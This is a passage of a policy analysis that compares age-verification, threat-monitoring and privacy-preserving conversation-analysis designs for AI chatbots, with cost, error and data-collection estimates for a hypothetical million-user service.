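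It could even estimate how many minors a company has missed. Suppose a model judges that a child wrote 3% of the conversations on adult accounts. Tests on users of known age show that it recognises 60% of children's conversations and wrongly marks 1% of adults'. If x is the true share written by children, then

0.60x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.03

which gives x ≈ 3.4%. The company could publish that figure without restricting anyone. If it instead restricted the accounts behind the marked conversations, about a third of those conversations would have come from adults. The estimate still requires software to analyse what people write, but a sample is enough, whereas enforcement has to cover everyone.

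A regulator would need to change parts of Anthropic's pilot. The company reviewed every description before releasing it, and removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. It withheld descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, which is sensible for public data, but a regulator would particularly want that information. The researchers also could not check the categories against the conversations. Anthropic warns that its descriptions tend to overstate harm and cannot be used to measure how common a problem is. To measure that, it recommends fixed categories with an option for "nothing notable".

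### Whether private analysis makes mass analysis easier to accept

Privacy-preserving analysis could lead people to accept monitoring they would otherwise resist. The public would probably object if a company planned to have staff read a billion conversations. The company can now say that nobody reads them, and at Clio's 2024 cost it could analyse all of them for about $490,000. It can also change the purpose of the monitoring by rewriting one question, for example from whether users are planning violence to which users are planning a protest. It could then restore the link to accounts, as Anthropic does for safety work. Differential privacy would not prevent harm to a group, because it is designed to preserve facts about large numbers of people.

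In 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. Security researchers warned that governments could demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that a system like Clio could threaten civil liberties and that some users may find it invasive. They reply that its techniques were already widespread, and that Anthropic limits access, keeps as little data as it can and does not let Clio analyse conversations by location. They also argue that the public benefits from knowing how people use AI and that disclosing the system is better than running it in secret.

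The reply is persuasive where a company already scans every conversation for violations, since Clio then adds little surveillance and can expose the scanner's mistakes. It is a weaker defence against function creep, because Anthropic sets the limits on access and location and can change them. Hardware that releases only approved totals would be harder to repurpose quietly, since answering a new question would require new code with a different fingerprint. But that helps only if someone outside the company checks the fingerprint and can object to the change.

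## What the cases share and where the designs differ

Clio is the only one of the nine cases in which a company can learn something useful without establishing a fact about a particular user. The other eight differ in which fact they require, how much data they collect to establish it, and how well anyone has measured the results.

| Case | Fact needed | Data collected | Who holds it, and for how long | Known errors | Evidence of protection |
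|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's age prediction | Under or over 18 | Account activity and topics; a selfie or ID on appeal | OpenAI holds the account data; Persona deletes images within 7 days | Missed about 12% of minors at times; no figure for adults | Teen accounts refused romantic role play in tests, but crisis help was uneven |
| UK age checks | Over 18 | Mostly face scans | Services and suppliers, from an hour to 30 days | Inference may miss many children; few appeal figures | Checks seem to turn children away from pornography; mixed results on social media |
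| Discord appeals | Old enough for the account | Photos of faces and IDs | Support desk, possibly 60 days after a case closed | No error rate; a breach exposed about 70,000 users' ID photos | No figures on mistakes corrected |
| Australian rules | Over 16 or over 18 | Account data, then face scans or stronger proof | Platforms and vendors, which must destroy it after use | Face software passed 73% of 15-year-olds at a limit of 16 | Children with accounts fell from 52% to 42% |
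| US chatbot laws | Age bracket, or over 18 | A typed birth date, a face scan or an ID | Device makers, services and vendors; limits vary by law | None measured yet | None yet |
| European age app | Over 18 | An official record at enrolment | The issuer; the phone keeps a credential for up to 3 months | Sites cannot detect lending | Pilots only |
| Threat monitoring | Intent to harm | Every conversation | OpenAI, and the police after a referral | Missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker; no false-alarm rate | One known arrest and conviction; no overall outcomes |
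| Cyber and biology checks | Identity, profession and permission | IDs, business evidence and conversations | Persona and the AI companies; often 30 days or more for conversations | No published rates | None published |
| Clio | Patterns across many users | A sample of conversations | Anthropic; most analysts see only group descriptions | Put 94% of test conversations under the right topic | Found a spam network |

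Companies have published very little about people they wrongly restrict or flag. Anthropic comes closest to reporting this, and its users' successful appeals suggest that at least 0.4% of its bans in the first half of 2026 were mistakes. Academic research has a related gap. Ma and colleagues extracted 251 age-check processes from the literature, but only 159 were fully described, from the evidence to the final decision, and the decision was the part most often left out.

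The evidence that age checks protect children is strongest where the check keeps a child off a page. Ofcom reports that 65% of the visits children made to pornography sites in its tracking study lasted less than ten seconds. A child usually keeps talking to a chatbot after it identifies them as a minor, so protection also depends on what the chatbot writes next.

### One million users and five designs

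Imagine a chatbot with a million users, 20,000 at each age from 13 to 62. That makes 100,000 of them minors. The provider wants to keep minors out of the adult version and can choose among five designs:

- Behavioural inference: the provider guesses ages from account activity. Adults it restricts by mistake take a selfie, and those whose selfie fails show a document.
- A face check for all: everyone takes a selfie, and anyone whose estimated age is below a challenge age of 21 must show a document.
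- A device signal: the user's phone or computer sends an age bracket, based on a birth date that nobody has checked.
- An anonymous proof: an issuer confirms an adult's age from a record, and the adult then proves to the chatbot only that they are over 18.
- Protection for everyone: all users get the version meant for minors.

Evidence supports only some of the inputs. The figures on minors who use ChatGPT come from the Wall Street Journal, as reported by The Decoder. The share of people without a passport or driving licence comes from *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban*, a weaker source.

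| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minors among all users | 10% | Reported, roughly, for ChatGPT |
| Minors missed by inference | 12% | Reported for ChatGPT "at times" |
| Adults wrongly restricted by inference | 5% | Assumed |
| Those adults whose selfie fails | 10% | Assumed |
| Average error of a face estimate | 2 years | Assumed; tests of good software range from about 2 to 5 years |
| Minors whose device reports an adult | 20% | Assumed |
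| Adults whose device reports a minor | 1% | Assumed |
| Minors who borrow an adult's proof | 5% | Assumed |
| Adults with no document to enrol with | 6% | Reported for UK residents aged 16 and over |
| Other adults who must show the issuer a document | 50% | Assumed; the rest use a bank or similar body that knows their age |

The results follow by multiplication, except for the face check, which uses the same bell curve as the earlier British example.

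| Design | Minors missed | Adults restricted or sent to another check | Data collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural inference | 12,000 | 45,000 | Analysis of 1 million accounts, 45,000 selfies, 4,500 documents |
| Face check for all | 1,800 | 72,000 | 1 million selfies, 72,000 documents |
| Device signal | 20,000 | 9,000 | 1 million age brackets |
| Anonymous proof | 5,000 | 54,000 | 423,000 documents, which only issuers see |
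| Protection for everyone | 0 | 900,000 | No data about age |

The device signal burdens the fewest adults but misses the most minors. The anonymous proof requires far more documents than any other design, although the chatbot company never sees them. Inference requires few documents, but the provider has to analyse every account for as long as it is in use.

### How the ranking changes

The face check does well because of its challenge age. Without one, it would miss about 15,000 minors, more than inference does, and only 25,000 adults would have to show a document. It also depends on accurate software. If the average error were three years, about what the Australian trial measured for people with the darkest skin, the check would miss almost 7,000 minors even with a challenge age of 21.

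The estimate of 4,500 documents for inference is probably too low. It is reasonable if the wrongly restricted adults are of all ages, because the face software would then put about 8% of them below 21. If they were all between 18 and 24, the software would put half of them below 21, and 22,500 would need a document. Minors can also take the selfie. If all 88,000 minors caught by inference tried it, about 1,600 would pass with a challenge age of 21. About 13,000 would pass without a challenge age, so a lax appeals process could more than double the number of missed minors.

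The device signal relies on parents to set the right age. Lueks and colleagues cite a survey in which about 47% of parents fully used the controls on their children's smartphones. If only 47% of minors' devices held the right age, the signal would miss 53,000 minors. California's system should do better, because the device has to ask for an age during setup. The signal would miss fewer minors than inference if under 12% of minors had a device that reported them as adults. Browser access could increase the amount of data this design requires. If 30% of users came through a browser and had to take the face check instead, about 22,000 adults would have to show a document.

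An anonymous proof compares better when people use many services, because one enrolment covers them all. If each service ran its own face check on the same million people, it would take six services for the checks to require more documents than enrolment. If adults had to enrol again every three months, as the European app requires, it would take 24 services in a year. The number of adults left out also varies by country. Lueks and colleagues report an estimate that 11% of US adults have no driver's licence or similar photo ID. At that rate, the design would exclude 99,000 adults.

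Protection for everyone works much better if the provider offers a face check to anyone who asks for the adult version. If 30% of adults and 30% of minors ask, about 500 minors get through and 22,000 adults show a document. Both numbers are lower than with a face check for all, and 700,000 people never take a selfie. The other 630,000 adults keep the restricted version, presumably because they don't mind it much. If fewer than about 6% of adults ask, this design requires fewer documents than inference. It therefore suits a narrow restriction, such as a ban on romantic role play, better than New York's long list of banned features.

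Users might rank the designs differently. In a 2024 Australian study that Lueks and colleagues cite, adults were least comfortable with technology that tracks their online activity to guess their age, even though it requires the least of them. Only about 16% were comfortable with it, compared with 38% for a face scan or voice print. Every age group was most comfortable with tokens that confirm a person's age without revealing other details.

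The example covers a single service, so it leaves out minors who go elsewhere. Ofcom found that, by April 2026, around 90% of the busier pornography services it analysed had age checks, compared with 25% or fewer of the least busy. A design that misses very few minors does less good if they can easily switch to a service that doesn't check.

### Four properties of an age check

Liu and Scheffler (2026), in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations*, propose a model for weighing such differences. The model is meant to help engineers and others who are not lawyers apply the US Supreme Court's test from *Paxton*, and it describes an age check by four properties:

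- *Assurance* is the probability that the check correctly identifies a minor who tries to get in.
- *Data Protection* falls as the check collects or infers more sensitive information, or makes a person's activities easier to link.
- *Business Convenience* is how easily a company can run the check, including how many customers it loses.
- *Consumer Convenience* is how easily adults can get in.

Liu and Scheffler apply the model to a Tennessee law on websites with content harmful to minors. The law requires a site to match a live photo of the user with their ID and to verify them again after 60 minutes. This raises Assurance, because it is harder for a child to take over a parent's session, but it makes the check worse for adults and businesses and exposes more data. The law also requires verifiers to keep "anonymized age-verification data" for at least seven years. In Liu and Scheffler's analysis,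 that reduces privacy and adds costs without helping to keep minors out.

The model is most useful for finding rules like this one, which have drawbacks but no matching benefit. It cannot determine how many missed minors would justify 1,000 extra documents. It also fits AI services less well than the pornography sites it mainly addresses.

Assurance covers only access, so a provider could score perfectly on it and still offer a poor teen version. A pornography site protects a child by turning the child away, but a chatbot that correctly identifies a 14-year-old still has to respond well when the child writes about suicide.

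In the model, Data Protection concerns the data that a check uses. A chatbot's most sensitive data is often its conversations, which the company may store whether or not it checks ages. Replacing inference with an anonymous proof of age would stop the company from using conversations to guess ages, but a thief could still steal them.

The model treats a wrongly restricted adult as a loss of Consumer Convenience, which is a reasonable description of an extra selfie but a poor one of a police visit to someone who was writing a crime novel. Liu and Scheffler suggest that the model could extend to other restrictions, such as checking that a user is human or lives in a particular area. To cover threat monitoring, the model would need a separate measure of the harm from false alarms.

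Providers may also need to know where a user lives. Many state age-check laws apply only to minors who live in the state or have stayed there for some time, which in Kentucky means more than 31 consecutive days. A user's internet address does not reliably show this, so a provider must either collect more data about where people live or apply the strictest law more widely.

### How errors in light checks lead to heavier ones

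In the age cases, errors in an easy check regularly lead to a more intrusive check. ChatGPT sends adults it mistakes for minors to Persona, and British face checks send many young adults to a second method. Failing to detect minors can also lead to more intrusive checks, as Ofcom's response to weak age inference shows. In the million-user example, each additional percentage point of adults wrongly restricted leads to 9,000 more selfies and 900 more documents.

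This effect is stronger when the mistake matters more to the user. An adult who uses a chatbot for recipes may never notice that they have the teen version, and someone who sees a crisis number they don't need has no reason to prove anything. More accurate checks can also reduce the demand for identification, as with Anthropic's more precise cyber filters.

Doubt about who is using a device can also lead to heavier checks, even when the original check was correct. Tennessee's hourly photo match addresses the risk that a child will use a session an adult has opened. A chatbot company could check for the same problem by looking for changes in how the user writes, but it would have to keep analysing conversations after the age check.

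### Separating identity from use

The Discord breach was especially harmful because it exposed people's identities together with their accounts. In the European design, a breach at an issuer would not reveal who uses a companion chatbot.

Hiring an outside vendor may not achieve this separation. When a check takes place just before someone enters a site, Lueks and colleagues consider it very difficult, if not impossible, to stop the checker from learning which site it is. Checking in advance and storing the result on the user's device solves this problem but makes lending easier.

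Separation does much less to prevent identity theft, because a criminal can misuse a stolen licence scan without knowing which websites its owner visits. In the million-user example, the anonymous proof still requires 423,000 people to show documents to issuers, so prompt deletion still matters. Separation can also fail because users often reveal who they are to the chatbot. For exploit code, complete separation would prevent investigators from tracing an attack to the person who requested the code.

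### Age is easier to prove than intent

A phone can prove that its owner is over 18 without revealing anything else, so the best privacy technology can restrict romantic role play to adults. It doesn't help a company detect a user who is planning a shooting, because the company has to look for intent in conversations, where most flags are wrong.

Knowing a user's age can still help prevent serious harm, since teenagers have died after long conversations with chatbots. Whether some dangerous requests are acceptable depends on permission, which can be easier to prove than intent. For example, a website's owner can show that they control the site.

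Governments may also require proof of a fact because it is easy to prove, even if it has little to do with the harm. Lueks and colleagues warn that no technical measure can restrict these systems to checking age, and that the systems could also check nationality or residence status. Liu and Scheffler expect more laws that require similar verification of other attributes.

### When legal limits on data work

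Many US states already limit what companies may keep. Liu and Scheffler counted 25 states with active age-verification laws in January 2026. Eighteen prohibit keeping personal information after the check, and another five prohibit keeping verification data at any time. These prohibitions are not evidence that a company has deleted a photograph, and the Australian trial found that some providers kept more data than they needed.

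Some such limits can work without an audit. If a face check runs on the user's phone, for example, the company has no image to delete. Lueks and colleagues recommend that laws require specific properties, such as unlinkability and processing on the user's device. They argue that general principles like "data minimisation" let companies claim that very different systems comply, including some invasive ones.

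An audit also cannot protect data that a court orders a company to keep, such as the deleted chats in OpenAI's copyright case.

Audits matter most for data that a company must hold, such as a document under review in an appeal. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* describes existing international standards as a strong basis for certifying individual providers.
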